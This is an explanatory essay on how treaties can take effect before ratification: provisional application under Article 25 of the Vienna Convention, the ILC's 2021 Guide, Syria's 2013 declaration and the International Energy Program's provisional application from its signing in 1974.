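# Provisional application and other shortcuts past treaty ratification in international regimes created after a shock

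## How a treaty takes effect, and where the time goes

The Agreement on an International Energy Program (IEP Agreement) is a treaty under which industrial countries keep emergency oil reserves and share oil when supplies fail. Sixteen countries signed it in Paris on 18 November 1974, a year after an Arab oil embargo had caught them unprepared. That same month they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which carries out the agreement. According to the IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), the agency's governing board first met on the day of signature, and the signatories began to apply the agreement at once. The treaty did not enter into force, meaning it was not fully binding, until 19 January 1976, fourteen months after the signing.

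Under most treaties, states have no substantive obligations until the formalities are complete, which can take years. After a shock such as an oil embargo or a nuclear accident, governments have sometimes wanted obligations to begin sooner, and treaty law offers a few ways to do this. Each shortens a different part of the ordinary procedure.

### From negotiation to signature

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) is the official British text of the convention that codifies how treaties take effect. The process can be slow. The convention itself opened for signature in May 1969 and the United Kingdom ratified it in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

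Government delegates negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it. Adoption settles the wording but does not commit any state to carry out the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must consent to adoption. At an international conference, a two-thirds vote is enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Disagreement over the wording can delay a treaty, and so can a wait between adoption and signature. The UN General Assembly adopted the Accra Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents on 15 December 2025, but the United Nations announced that it would open for signature in Ghana only in the second half of 2026.

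Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without further papers. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document in which one of those three authorises a named person to sign. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) says the UN will not accept that person's signature without this document.

States sign most multilateral treaties subject to ratification. Such a signature does not yet oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as an expression of willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The signature entitles the state to ratify later but does not oblige it to.

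### The wait for national approval

The American legal scholar Curtis Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, traces the practice of signing treaties without committing to them to the late eighteenth century. When monarchs held the power to make treaties, their agents could commit the state by signing, and ratification only confirmed that the agent had been authorized to do so. The United States and revolutionary France then reserved the right to decide after signing whether to be bound, because their executives could not commit the country alone.

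The same division of power explains much of the delay today. An American president often needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or of majorities in both houses of Congress. French and German governments need parliament's approval for certain categories of treaty. Bradley notes that even a government that could commit the country by itself may prefer to wait while it studies the treaty's implications, gauges the reaction at home or passes the laws it will need to comply.

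Few treaties set a deadline for ratification, so generally nothing forces a state to ratify quickly. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988.

A favourable vote in parliament does not complete ratification either. "Ratification" can mean the national approval that a constitution requires, or the international act by which a state tells other states that it accepts the obligations. The United Nations handbook stresses that only the international act establishes consent to be bound. To ratify internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or someone holding full powers from one of them, signs a formal instrument, and the state delivers it to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. Belgium is the depositary for the IEP Agreement, and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550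 treaties. A government can still withhold the instrument after parliament has approved the treaty.

### The wait for other states

One state's consent rarely brings a treaty into force. If a treaty has no rule for its entry into force, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook*, this default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Negotiators instead write the number of consents required into the treaty. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two, the 2003 tobacco convention forty, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sixty.

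Most treaties then add a waiting period, from thirty days to twelve months, which gives states time to put legislation in place and the depositary time to notify them. A state that consents after the treaty enters into force usually has its own waiting period, so the treaty can bind some countries well before others.

The simplest rule is that a treaty takes effect once a set number of countries have ratified it. Where a treaty would be pointless without certain countries, negotiators make those countries' consent a condition. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states it names, so any one of them can hold it up for everybody. CTBTO's *Signature and Ratification Guide*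 (2024), from the organisation preparing for the treaty's operation, was still explaining to governments how to sign and ratify it 28 years later.

But a treaty with a demanding threshold can still take effect quickly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least eleven consents from states or regional organisations representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. According to the United Nations handbook, it entered into force on its target date, 1 January 1989. Speed seems to depend mostly on whether the indispensable states want the treaty. A weighted threshold adds months if they all do, but if one does not, the others cannot bring the treaty into force however quickly they ratify.

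### International duties and national rules

Entry into force creates obligations between states. National law decides whether officials, courts and companies inside a country must follow the same rules. In the United Kingdom, for instance, a treaty does not become domestic law until Parliament implements it.

The two systems can therefore diverge, and international law puts the risk on the state. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for consent given in violation of a state's own rules on who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

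Members of the oil treaty promised one another to hold reserves, restrain demand and share oil, but oil companies owned or handled much of this oil. No provision of the treaty addresses companies or individuals. The IEA regards the treaty as not "self-executing", meaning that it does not operate automatically as national law. Governments that lacked the power to give the necessary orders had to get it from their legislatures. Some members did so while ratifying, some passed a specific statute, and some relied on broader laws for energy emergencies.

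Every shortcut is limited because a government can bring forward the date on which it owes a duty to other states and still lack the legal means to perform it. This problem is smallest for duties that a ministry can perform with its existing staff and budget, such as sending information to other governments, and greatest for duties that depend on what private firms do.

### What signature alone requires

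Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it has made clear that it will not become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

Judging by the drafting history that Bradley reconstructs, this duty was meant to require less than interim compliance. The article's forerunner, a Harvard research project of 1935, started from the position that a signatory had no duty to perform the treaty, though good faith might sometimes forbid it to make performance impossible or more difficult. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, was at first unwilling to go even that far. J. L. Brierly,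 who initially led its work on treaties, thought the duty was moral rather than legal. His successor, Hersch Lauterpacht, accepted a legal duty but confined it to acts in bad faith that aimed to deprive the other side of the treaty's benefits.

The Harvard examples show the kind of conduct the drafters had in mind, in which a state undermines a treaty before ratifying it. In one, a state agrees to deliver the products of a forest, then destroys the forest before ratification. In another, a state promises not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds the fortifications while ratification is pending.

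Decisions by courts and tribunals add little. In *Megalidis v Turkey* (1928), an arbitral tribunal held that Turkey had invalidly seized a Greek national's property after a peace treaty was signed but before it entered into force. But Turkey had become a party by the time of the decision, so the case does not settle what a signatory owes if it never ratifies.

Article 18 would have achieved very little if applied to the IEP Agreement, which required each member to hold enough oil to sustain consumption for sixty days without net imports. A signatory bound only by Article 18 might have been in breach if it had deliberately run down its stocks to defeat the scheme. But it would not have had to buy oil, answer a request for data or share oil with another country.

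Article 18 has more force where a treaty limits or reduces something that states already have. Manfred Lachs, a Polish member of the Commission, argued that if countries signed a treaty to reduce their armed forces, one that enlarged them before ratifying would violate the duty. On that view, the article can work as a partial standstill, but a signatory can end it by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 and gave the UN such a notice in May 2002, which Bradley considers consistent with the article.

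### Three ways to start sooner

Provisional application means applying a treaty, or part of it, by agreement before it has entered into force for the state concerned. The signatories of the IEP Agreement used it to start work on the first day. National approval and deposit must still follow, and the entry threshold must still be met, for the treaty to become fully binding. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits provisional application. Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), it is legally binding but not a means of bypassing domestic procedures. It lets states begin without waiting for the slowest parliament, but the risk is that governments may take on obligations their parliaments have not yet examined.

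A definitive signature expresses a state's consent to be bound, so no ratification is needed. If the treaty also needs only a few parties to enter into force, the wait for other countries is shorter. The agreement that set up the University for Peace, for example, was to enter into force on the day that ten states from more than one continent had signed or acceded to it. The two conventions on nuclear accidents that states adopted in September 1986, after Chernobyl, also allowed consent by signature. Definitive signature is common in bilateral treaties but rare in multilateral ones, because it helps only a state whose executive may commit the country alone or whose legislature has approved the treaty beforehand. Treaties that offer it therefore usually offer ratification as well. When the UN is the depositary, it treats a signature as subject to ratification unless the signatory confirms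 otherwise in writing.

The remaining route avoids a new treaty. An international organisation that already has the power to bind its members can adopt the new rules as a decision. Members do not have to go through signature, ratification and deposit again, because they accepted the organisation's powers when they joined. The council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of industrial countries, established the IEA by such a decision on 15 November 1974, with effect from the same day. Three days later the agency's governing board adopted the entire energy programme by a further binding decision.

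This route depends on an organisation with suitable members and powers, and on its voting rules. The OECD council needed unanimity. France stayed outside the agency at first, and the founders could not be sure until shortly before the meeting that it would abstain rather than block the decision. According to the IEA, the founders could have put the whole programme into the council's decision. They also signed a treaty, partly because they wanted their parliaments' commitment.

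## Provisional application in international law: how it starts, binds and ends

The founders of the IEA could apply their treaty from the day they signed it because Article 68 of the IEP Agreement provided for provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention sets the general rule. Under its first paragraph, states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, pending its entry into force, if the treaty so provides or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". Under the second, a state ends its provisional application by notifying the other states that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed otherwise.

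The article does not settle whether a state is liable for breaking a treaty that it applies only provisionally, what happens to existing debts when the state stops applying it, or what follows if its government had no constitutional power to agree. The International Law Commission took up these questions in 2012 and finished in 2021 with the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (ILC Guide), a set of twelve guidelines with commentaries. The Commission regards most of the Guide as a statement of existing law and some of it as recommendation. Member states gave it cautious approval in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), resolution 76/113, which took note of the Guide, annexed its text and underlined the "essentially voluntary and optional nature" of the practice. The Guide is not binding, and its authority depends on how well it reflects the convention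 and what governments do.

### From "entry into force" to "application"

The Commission's draft of Article 25, finished in 1966, covered treaties that "enter into force provisionally". The UN Secretariat's *Provisional application of treaties* (2013) traces how the wording changed. Most members thought they were describing something governments already did, particularly in trade and customs agreements, and they took the 1966 phrase from the treaties themselves.

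Paul Reuter, a French member, objected in 1965 that the phrase was wrong. He argued that entry into force brings a whole treaty into operation, including its institutions and final clauses, whereas governments in practice arranged to apply the substantive rules immediately. His Italian colleague Roberto Ago thought there were two practices. Some treaties were in force from signature and would lapse if ratification failed. Others were not in force, but a secondary agreement between the signatories obliged them to apply some or all of the clauses in the meantime. Humphrey Waldock, who led the Commission's work on treaties at the time, considered the difference doctrinal and kept the familiar phrase.

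Governments reopened the question at the Vienna diplomatic conference that turned the draft into a convention. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *26th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) is the official record of the first debate, in which Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia proposed replacing provisional "entry into force" with provisional "application". The Czechoslovak delegate said there could hardly be two entries into force. Italy's delegate wanted to distinguish application, a question of practice, from entry into force, a formal legal notion. Iraq's delegate disagreed because he saw no legal difference between the two except in timing. Waldock, who attended as an expert, defended the old wording, arguing that states cannot apply any provision of a treaty until some instrument is in force, whether the treaty or a side agreement. The committee adopted the change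 by 72 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

The new word allowed a government to argue that it had promised nothing, if application was only a matter of practice. According to the UN Secretariat, the Netherlands had already warned that people might understand "provisional application" as a non-binding arrangement. In 1969 India argued that any obligations would come from the signatory's general duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, which is now Article 18. On that reading, provisional application would have added almost nothing to an ordinary signature. Britain and Norway replied that the basic rule that states must perform their treaties in good faith (*pacta sunt servanda*) covered provisional application too. Yugoslavia proposed an article to confirm this, but the drafting committee left it out because it thought the point self-evident.

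The conference adopted the provision by 87 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions.

### How states agree, and when the duties begin

Provisional application always rests on agreement, and Guideline 4 of the ILC Guide covers the forms that agreement can take. The simplest is a clause in the treaty, which may commit every signatory or give each one a choice. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a state can opt in by declaring, when it signs or ratifies, that it will apply two of the treaty's articles provisionally. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 commits signatories to provisional application unless they declare that they are not able to accept it.

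A 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining, which modified part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, applied provisionally to every state that had consented to its adoption in the UN General Assembly, unless the state notified the depositary otherwise before 16 November 1994. Gómez-Robledo (2013), the lawyer who led the Commission's project, cites this as a case of tacit consent in *First report on the provisional application of treaties*. A government could take on treaty duties by supporting the text in the General Assembly and then not opting out.

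If the treaty has no clause on provisional application, states can still agree to it separately, even through an informal exchange of notes. In Madrid in 2009, parties to the European Convention on Human Rights agreed separately to apply parts of a delayed protocol on the convention's supervisory system provisionally. An international organisation or a conference can also adopt a decision that provides for provisional application. According to the International Law Commission, the decision must reflect the agreement of the states concerned, expressed as the organisation's rules require.

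Article 25 refers to "negotiating States", but the Commission dropped the phrase from its own general rule because states that had not negotiated a treaty had also come to apply it provisionally. Montenegro became independent in 2006, after the human rights protocol was negotiated, but could still apply the protocol's provisions early under the Madrid agreement. Some states also acceded to commodity agreements that had never entered into force and that existing members were applying provisionally.

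The parties also choose how much of the treaty to apply. The Commission explained in 1966 that governments often began with one part to meet an immediate need or prepare for the rest. This can be useful when a treaty sets up a monitoring body, because the body can start work before the treaty is in force.

Under Guideline 5, the duties begin on whatever date or event the parties have agreed, commonly signature, a fixed date, a notification or a decision by an organisation. They can begin very soon after signature. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their trade and cooperation agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021. They had to extend provisional application once, at the end of February, to 30 April.

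Provisional application can also continue for one state after the treaty has entered into force for others. A state that has not finished its national procedures then owes the treaty's duties both to the full parties and to any other states still applying the treaty provisionally.

### Syria's declaration of 2013

Guideline 4 includes one more route to provisional application, which the Commission calls exceptional. A single state declares that it will apply a treaty provisionally, even though the treaty has no clause allowing this and nobody agreed to it beforehand. The Commission gives Syria as its example.

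In September 2013 Syria was one of seven countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must destroy their chemical weapons. Syria promised to join as part of a Russian plan to avoid American air strikes, and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until its membership took effect. The convention does not provide for provisional application, and its negotiators had not discussed it.

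Accounts differed on what the declaration had achieved. A Reuters story in The Forward, *Doubts Persist As Syria Becomes Full Member of Anti-Chemical Weapons Treaty*, quoted Syria's UN envoy as saying that the country was now a full member, and a UN official who thought a few more steps were necessary. The OPCW (2013), which carries out the convention, referred to a Syrian "request" for provisional application and forwarded it to the member states, which it expected to consider Syria's plea for technical assistance in the same context. A United Nations (2013) chronology likewise describes a request for early application. Syria deposited its accession on 14 September. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (2013), the convention took effect for Syria, its 190th party, on 14 October, so the declaration had only about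 a month to cover.

Neither the member states nor the OPCW objected. Under the ILC Guide, however, the other states must expressly accept the declaration, preferably in writing, before the treaty applies provisionally between them and the state that made it.

The requirement follows from Article 25, which is based on consent. A treaty gives each party rights against the others and duties towards them, and one government cannot create both by announcing them. Silence is also poor evidence of agreement, since a government may still be studying the matter or may not want to discourage a move it welcomes. Venezuela's delegate made a similar point at the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties in 1968, saying that states would have to consent expressly to provisional application.

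Syria is an awkward example of this rule because the International Law Commission records that no one objected, which is not enough under its own test, and mentions no express acceptance. On a strict reading, it is doubtful that the convention ever applied provisionally between Syria and the other parties. Syria may still have bound itself by its own promise, but a separate body of law governs unilateral promises, and the Commission left it aside. The OPCW's word "request" was closer to what the Guide now requires, because other governments can accept a request.

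### What the duty amounts to

The change of wording had left open whether provisional application is legally binding. Under Guideline 6, it "produces a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty", or the part that the states have chosen, and they must perform that obligation in good faith. Agreements on provisional application often do not specify their legal effect, and in that case the obligation is binding. States that want a weaker commitment have to agree on it.

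There was little dispute about this guideline by the time the Commission drafted it. In his *Second report on the provisional application of treaties* (2014), Gómez-Robledo found that every government that had commented assumed provisional application had legal effects beyond the duty in Article 18. A state that applies a treaty provisionally must send the data or hold the stocks, which Article 18 alone would not require.

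Under Guideline 8, a state that breaches an obligation under a provisionally applied treaty commits an internationally wrongful act and is responsible for it, just as it would be if the treaty were in force. The Commission thought this followed from Guideline 6 but included it because the consequence was important.

Provisional application nevertheless differs from entry into force. According to the International Law Commission, it does not create "the whole range of rights and obligations" that come with consent to be bound, and not all the rules of treaty law govern it. The commentary does not list the rules that do not apply. The clearest difference is in how a state leaves, since the Vienna Convention's procedures for terminating a treaty in force do not generally apply. Provisional application is also not consent to be bound, so it does not count towards the threshold for entry into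 force. A state that begins applying a treaty provisionally before ratifying it remains free not to ratify. In 1969 Austria proposed requiring such a state to take a position on final acceptance within an adequate time, but the conference did not accept this.

Provisional application cannot change the treaty's content or affect the rights of states outside the arrangement. The Commission did not exclude in principle that a state could attach reservations to provisional application, but it found too little practice to lay down a rule.

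### How it ends and what survives

Provisional application usually ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned and full obligations replace the temporary ones. The drafters had more difficulty deciding whether a state could withdraw unilaterally before then.

The Commission's 1962 draft would have kept a state applying a treaty provisionally until the treaty entered into force or the states concerned agreed to stop. As the UN Secretariat recounts, the Netherlands objected that a government needed a way out if its parliament rejected the treaty. Belgium made the same objection and in 1968 proposed the text on which the second paragraph of Article 25 is based. Iran's delegation, however, thought that this text undermined the rule that states must keep their agreements, and Greece's delegation feared it would create insecurity, because governments in parliamentary systems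 can change their minds.

A state can end provisional application unilaterally, and its duties can stop as soon as the other states receive its notice. Poland proposed that notice take effect only after six months, but the conference did not adopt the idea. Half a century later, the International Law Commission considered borrowing a notice period from the rules on withdrawal from treaties in force, but decided against it for lack of practice and to preserve flexibility. The Commission does observe that treaties setting up institutions warrant more warning. Parties can write a notice period into the treaty themselves, and the negotiators of the Energy Charter Treaty set one of 60 days.

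Guideline 9 also covers cases that Article 25 does not mention. A state may want to stop provisional application temporarily but still intend to ratify. Or it may respond to a serious breach by suspending provisional application only towards the offender, and resume once the offender has remedied the breach. In both cases it must notify the others and specify its grounds.

Article 25 sets no limit on how long provisional application may last. Waldock had proposed in 1962 that a state could end it on six months' notice if entry into force was "unreasonably delayed", but other members found the phrase unclear. Grigory Tunkin, the Soviet member, feared that a state would use its own view of what was unreasonable to escape the treaty's terms. Waldock dropped the proposal and remarked that some treaties remained provisional throughout their lives, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade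 (GATT) was to do. Ceylon and India asked for a time limit at the Vienna conference but did not get one, so negotiators who want a limit have to include it in the treaty. Provisional application of the seabed agreement, for example, was to end on 16 November 1998 unless at least seven states from a specified group, five of them developed, had consented to be bound.

Italy's delegate asked in 1969 whether ending provisional application would undo what states had already done under the treaty or take effect only for the future. The conference adopted the article without settling the question. Under Guideline 9, termination does not normally affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose while the states were provisionally applying the treaty. If one country has supplied equipment on the treaty's terms and the recipient then withdraws, the recipient still has to pay for it.

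### When national law stands in the way

Guidelines 10 and 11 carry over the rules of Articles 27 and 46 of the Vienna Convention, under which national law does not excuse a party's failure to perform and only rarely invalidates its consent. Under Guideline 12, the parties may still agree from the outset that national law limits what each of them has to do.

Suppose that after an epidemic, thirty countries sign a treaty that requires each to report outbreaks within a day and release a tenth of its vaccine stock to the worst-affected country. They agree to apply it provisionally from signature. One of them, Varland, has plenty of vaccine, but private companies own it and no law allows the government to requisition it.

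In the simplest case, the treaty contains nothing about national law. Varland's foreign minister signs, a neighbour asks for vaccine, and the government replies that it has no legal power to seize any. Under Guideline 10, this is no defence, and Varland is responsible for breaching an international obligation even if its officials obeyed national law. It should have passed the necessary legislation first or declined to apply the treaty provisionally.

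Suppose that Varland's constitution states plainly that only parliament may agree to provisional application. Parliament refuses in a public vote, and the foreign minister signs anyway. Under Guideline 11, Varland can argue that its consent was invalid. It must show that the rule was of fundamental importance and that the violation was manifest, meaning objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. Varland would have a good case here, but a poor one if the minister had ignored an internal cabinet instruction or if Varland's lawyers disagreed about what the constitution required. Its lack of power to requisition vaccine would not help it, because Guideline 11 concerns only rules about who may agree to provisional application.

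In the last case, the treaty has a limitation clause, under which each signatory applies it provisionally only as far as its existing law allows. The law already lets Varland's health ministry report outbreaks, so Varland must report them from the first day. It need not release vaccine until parliament changes the law. If the neighbour complains, Varland can reply that the treaty did not oblige it to release vaccine during this period.

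Under the International Law Commission's guidelines, national law cannot release a state from a promise it validly made, but the parties can use national law to limit what they promise. The limitation need only be sufficiently clear in the treaty or other agreement that provides for provisional application, and states do not have to conclude a further agreement about it.

The wording of a clause can affect how much of a treaty a state applies provisionally. In a 1964 convention on a European pharmacopoeia, the signatories agreed to provisional application "in conformity with their respective constitutional systems". A free trade agreement between the European Free Trade Association and the Southern African Customs Union allows a state to apply it provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit". Under the second formula, the question seems to be whether a state may apply the agreement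 at all. Varland's clause requires a separate answer for each duty, and its partners cannot tell from the text what they will receive. The Yukos litigation against Russia depended on a clause of this general kind in the Energy Charter Treaty.

### The objections

At Vienna, the United States, South Korea and South Vietnam proposed deleting the article on provisional application from the convention. The record of the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties shows that the American delegate considered it unnecessary, because states could already agree on any manner of entry into force. He also complained that the draft defined neither the legal effects of provisional application nor how to end it. Japan's delegate doubted that provisional application was a distinct legal institution. He argued that in most cases governments actually undertook in parallel to apply a treaty's provisions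 within the limits of their own powers.

The conference addressed part of the American criticism by adding the paragraph on termination, and the Commission later covered legal effects in the Guide. Japan's point still has some force because a limitation clause can reduce provisional application to roughly what Japan's delegate described, but the remaining obligations are still binding.

The more lasting objection was constitutional. South Vietnam's delegate warned that states might commit themselves hastily "under the pressure of circumstances", without weighing the difficulties of later ratification. Switzerland's delegate saw a problem in the limits on a government's power to bind the state provisionally. According to the UN Secretariat, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said they could not support the article because it conflicted with their constitutions.

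Several delegations answered that a state with such difficulties should not conclude treaties that allow provisional application. The anxiety surprised Waldock, who thought the article protected constitutions because no state had to use the procedure. This is a complete answer in law, but it depends on a government respecting its own constitution when it is in a hurry. The procedure may bypass members of parliament, who have no part in the decision to use it.

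Some supporters valued provisional application because it avoided national procedures. Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the Commission, praised it in 1965 as an elegant way to overcome constitutional difficulties over ratification. Malaysia's delegate at Vienna commended it for avoiding the delay of going through "the traditional channels". Waldock described a narrower use, for urgent steps or for treaties that were clearly desirable and almost certain to win parliamentary approval.

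In 2013, Gómez-Robledo reported the harshest version of the critics' charge, that a government can use provisional application as a subterfuge to avoid seeking approval from a legislature it knows will refuse. His example was the maritime boundary agreement that the United States and Cuba signed in 1977. They agreed to apply it provisionally and extended the arrangement by exchanges of notes in 1979, 1981, 1983 and 1985.

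The Commission replies in its general commentary to the Guide that provisional application is neither a substitute for entry into force "nor a means of bypassing domestic procedures". None of the twelve guidelines enforces this, so any real check has to come from national law. A government that bypasses its parliament usually still binds the state, because Guideline 11 releases the state only after a manifest violation of a fundamental rule of its domestic law.

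Governments pressed this point while the Guide was in preparation, and some asked for a comparative study of their constitutions. Gómez-Robledo declined in his second report, partly because of the time it would take and partly because he thought national law irrelevant to the international effects of provisional application. But the information he had received by then suggests that national law determines how much time the procedure saves. Norway and Botswana reported that they used the same process to allow provisional application as to ratify a treaty. Such a state can still apply a treaty without waiting for other countries to ratify it, but it has to complete its own procedures first.

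## The International Energy Program: an agency at work on the day of signature

The sixteen founding members began to apply the IEP Agreement on 18 November 1974, before any of them had consented to be bound by it. Luxembourg was the first to consent, five months later. By then the IEA had an executive director and a work programme, and its members were supposed to be holding emergency oil reserves.

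After a conference in Washington in February 1974, officials met in Brussels from March to November to draft the agreement. According to the IEA, they expected national procedures to delay entry into force by at least another six months and wanted the programme to start before then.

### Three instruments in four days

The OECD council acted first, on 15 November. Its decision created the agency as an autonomous body within the OECD, named the sixteen members and gave a governing board the power to make decisions binding on them. The agency's staff would belong to the OECD secretariat, and its budget would be part of the OECD's. Finland, France and Greece abstained, though all three later joined the agency.

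The IEP Agreement could not have done this by itself. The negotiators were relying on the OECD framework, so their draft had no clause creating an organisation and no explicit provision on the agency's legal personality or its privileges and immunities. If the council had failed to agree, the negotiators would have had to rewrite the treaty before signature.

The council's decision listed the programme's aims, such as common reserves and oil sharing, but not its detailed rules, and left the board to adopt the programme. In the preamble, the OECD noted that some of its members intended to conclude a separate agreement. That agreement, signed on 18 November, contained the formulas for holding reserves, restraining demand and sharing oil. It made them treaty obligations between the states, with legal force independent of the OECD.

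At its first meeting, immediately after the signing, the governing board made the entire programme part of the agency's internal law and formally set up the committees described in the treaty. This also gave members' duties a second legal basis, since the board could bind members under powers the OECD council had recognised.

Under Article 68, provisional application began on 18 November "following the first meeting of the Governing Board". Read literally, this wording means the board met before the treaty applied even provisionally, so its authority at that meeting must have come from the council's decision three days earlier.

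The founders could have relied on binding decisions alone, but they had reason to want something stronger. During the 1973–74 crisis, European members of the OECD had not fully complied with a recommendation to hold oil stocks. They also lacked the political will to activate a 1972 scheme for sharing oil within Europe. The IEA concludes that voluntary or imprecise arrangements could not be relied on in a crisis. This is persuasive about the stocks, but less so about the sharing scheme, which was already a binding OECD decision. The scheme's weakness seems to have been loose drafting, which a treaty would not have fixed without better rules.

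A treaty had political advantages too. A government that sends scarce oil abroad during a shortage has to defend this to its voters, which is easier if parliament has approved the obligation. It also needs some assurance that the other members will make the same sacrifice. Provisional application began the legal duties at once, but parliamentary backing, which was part of the founders' reason for choosing a treaty, had to wait for ratification.

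### The wording of Article 68

The United Nations Treaty Series published the official 1974 text as *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977). The first paragraph of Article 68 is one sentence, and almost every phrase in it affects what the signatories had promised.

The provisional application clause begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 67". Article 67 contains the rules on consent to be bound and the threshold for entry into force, so these words allow the treaty to operate before either condition is met. The clause then refers to "this Agreement" without listing chapters, so the signatories agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally, including the oil-sharing rules. They could have started with easier parts, such as exchanging information.

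The IEP Agreement "shall be applied provisionally by all Signatory States", so signature alone obliged a state to start applying it. The Energy Charter Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty let signatories choose whether to apply them provisionally, but under the IEP Agreement a government that was unwilling to start immediately could only decline to sign.

Under the limitation clause, signatories had to apply the agreement "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation". The French text, which has equal authority, is easier to follow. It has signatories apply the agreement "dans toute la mesure compatible avec leur législation", or to the full extent compatible with their legislation. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (1975), the Dutch government's official publication of the treaty, includes both versions.

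The words "to the extent" suggest that a government had to consider each duty separately, as Varland did, though states have disputed similar wording in other treaties.

The clause's meaning is less obvious for a country that had no relevant law. A statute forbidding the government to interfere with company stocks would plainly be inconsistent with a duty to do so, but one could argue that the absence of a statute would not be. However, many governments cannot order companies to act without statutory authority, and the words "to the extent possible" seem to allow for this. The IEA reads the clause this way, as a commitment to carry out the programme as far as existing legislation permitted.

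A signatory had to try to close such gaps. Article 66 required every participating country, whether or not it had ratified, to take the measures needed to implement the agreement, "including any necessary legislative measures". The natural reading is that the limitation clause excused a government from what its law did not yet allow, while Article 66 obliged it to seek the missing powers. The clause no longer excused a member once it had consented to be bound and the treaty was in force for it.

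The governing board's decision also made the programme binding, and its operative paragraphs contain no limitation clause. Members could probably still rely on Article 68, because the board adopted the programme "in accordance with its terms", which included that article. The IEA also accepts that members could have relied on their national law throughout the provisional period. But a strict lawyer might have argued that the decision required what Article 68 excused under the treaty, so negotiators who use a treaty and a binding decision together would be wise to state expressly that the treaty's limits also apply to the decision.

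### Full members before ratification

Article 1.2 defines "Participating Countries" as states to which the agreement applies provisionally as well as those for which it is in force. Nearly all the treaty's rights and duties belong to participating countries, so states that had only signed could sit on the governing board, vote, share the agency's costs and claim oil in an emergency. The United States held 51 of the 148 votes from the first day, although it did not consent to be bound until January 1976. The same definition still appears in the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), which includes amendments up to February of that year.

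The emergency rules applied to these states too. If the group's oil supplies fell by at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption, each member had to cut its own consumption by 7 per cent. If supplies fell by at least 12 per cent, the required cut was 10 per cent. A formula then set how much of the remaining shortage each country should cover from its reserves. A country that had more oil than the formula allowed had to supply the surplus to others.

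This system was designed to start unless members stopped it. The process would begin when the agency's secretariat found that supplies had fallen far enough, or soon would. A committee then had 48 hours to meet and another 48 hours to report, after which the board had 48 hours to meet. Members had to carry out the measures within fifteen days of the board's confirming them, unless a special majority decided otherwise. Subject to the limitation clause, a government could thus have been required to start rationing and sharing oil within about three weeks of the finding, even if its parliament had not yet approved the treaty.

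The voting rules gave governments some protection. The board needed unanimity to impose obligations that the treaty did not already specify, although an abstention did not block a decision. A government could be outvoted on obligations already in the treaty. For example, the agreement provided for the reserve commitment to rise from 60 to 90 days of net oil imports, and a special majority could set the date from which the sharing formulas would assume the higher level. That majority needed 60 per cent of all the votes and the support of at least twelve of the sixteen countries.

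### A deadline that fourteen members missed

Article 67 gave the signatories until 1 May 1975 to notify Belgium, the depositary, that they consented to be bound. According to the IEA's dates, only Luxembourg (24 April) and Japan (30 April) did so in time. On 28 April, the Netherlands asked for an extension. According to Tractatenblad, the Dutch constitution required parliament to approve the treaty before it could enter into force for the Netherlands.

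If a state had missed the deadline, its provisional application would have stopped without any notice or vote, and under the OECD council's decision it would have been deemed to have left the agency. Provisional application could also end in two other ways. It usually ended when the agreement entered into force for the state concerned. A state could also notify Belgium that it would not consent, which ended its provisional application 60 days later.

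The governing board could extend a state's time limit for consenting by majority vote if the state asked. A majority required 60 per cent of the total votes and half of the general votes cast, and each country had three general votes. According to the IEA, the board granted every late signatory repeated extensions of about three to six months until it consented, usually asking the government to explain the delay and to finish as soon as possible.

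As a result, the deadline put pressure on governments but removed none of them from the program. The Netherlands, Austria and Belgium consented between March and July 1976, and Italy in February 1978. Turkey did so only in April 1981, after applying the agreement provisionally for almost six and a half years. The treaty did not limit the number of extensions, so provisional application could last as long as a majority of the board was willing to extend it.

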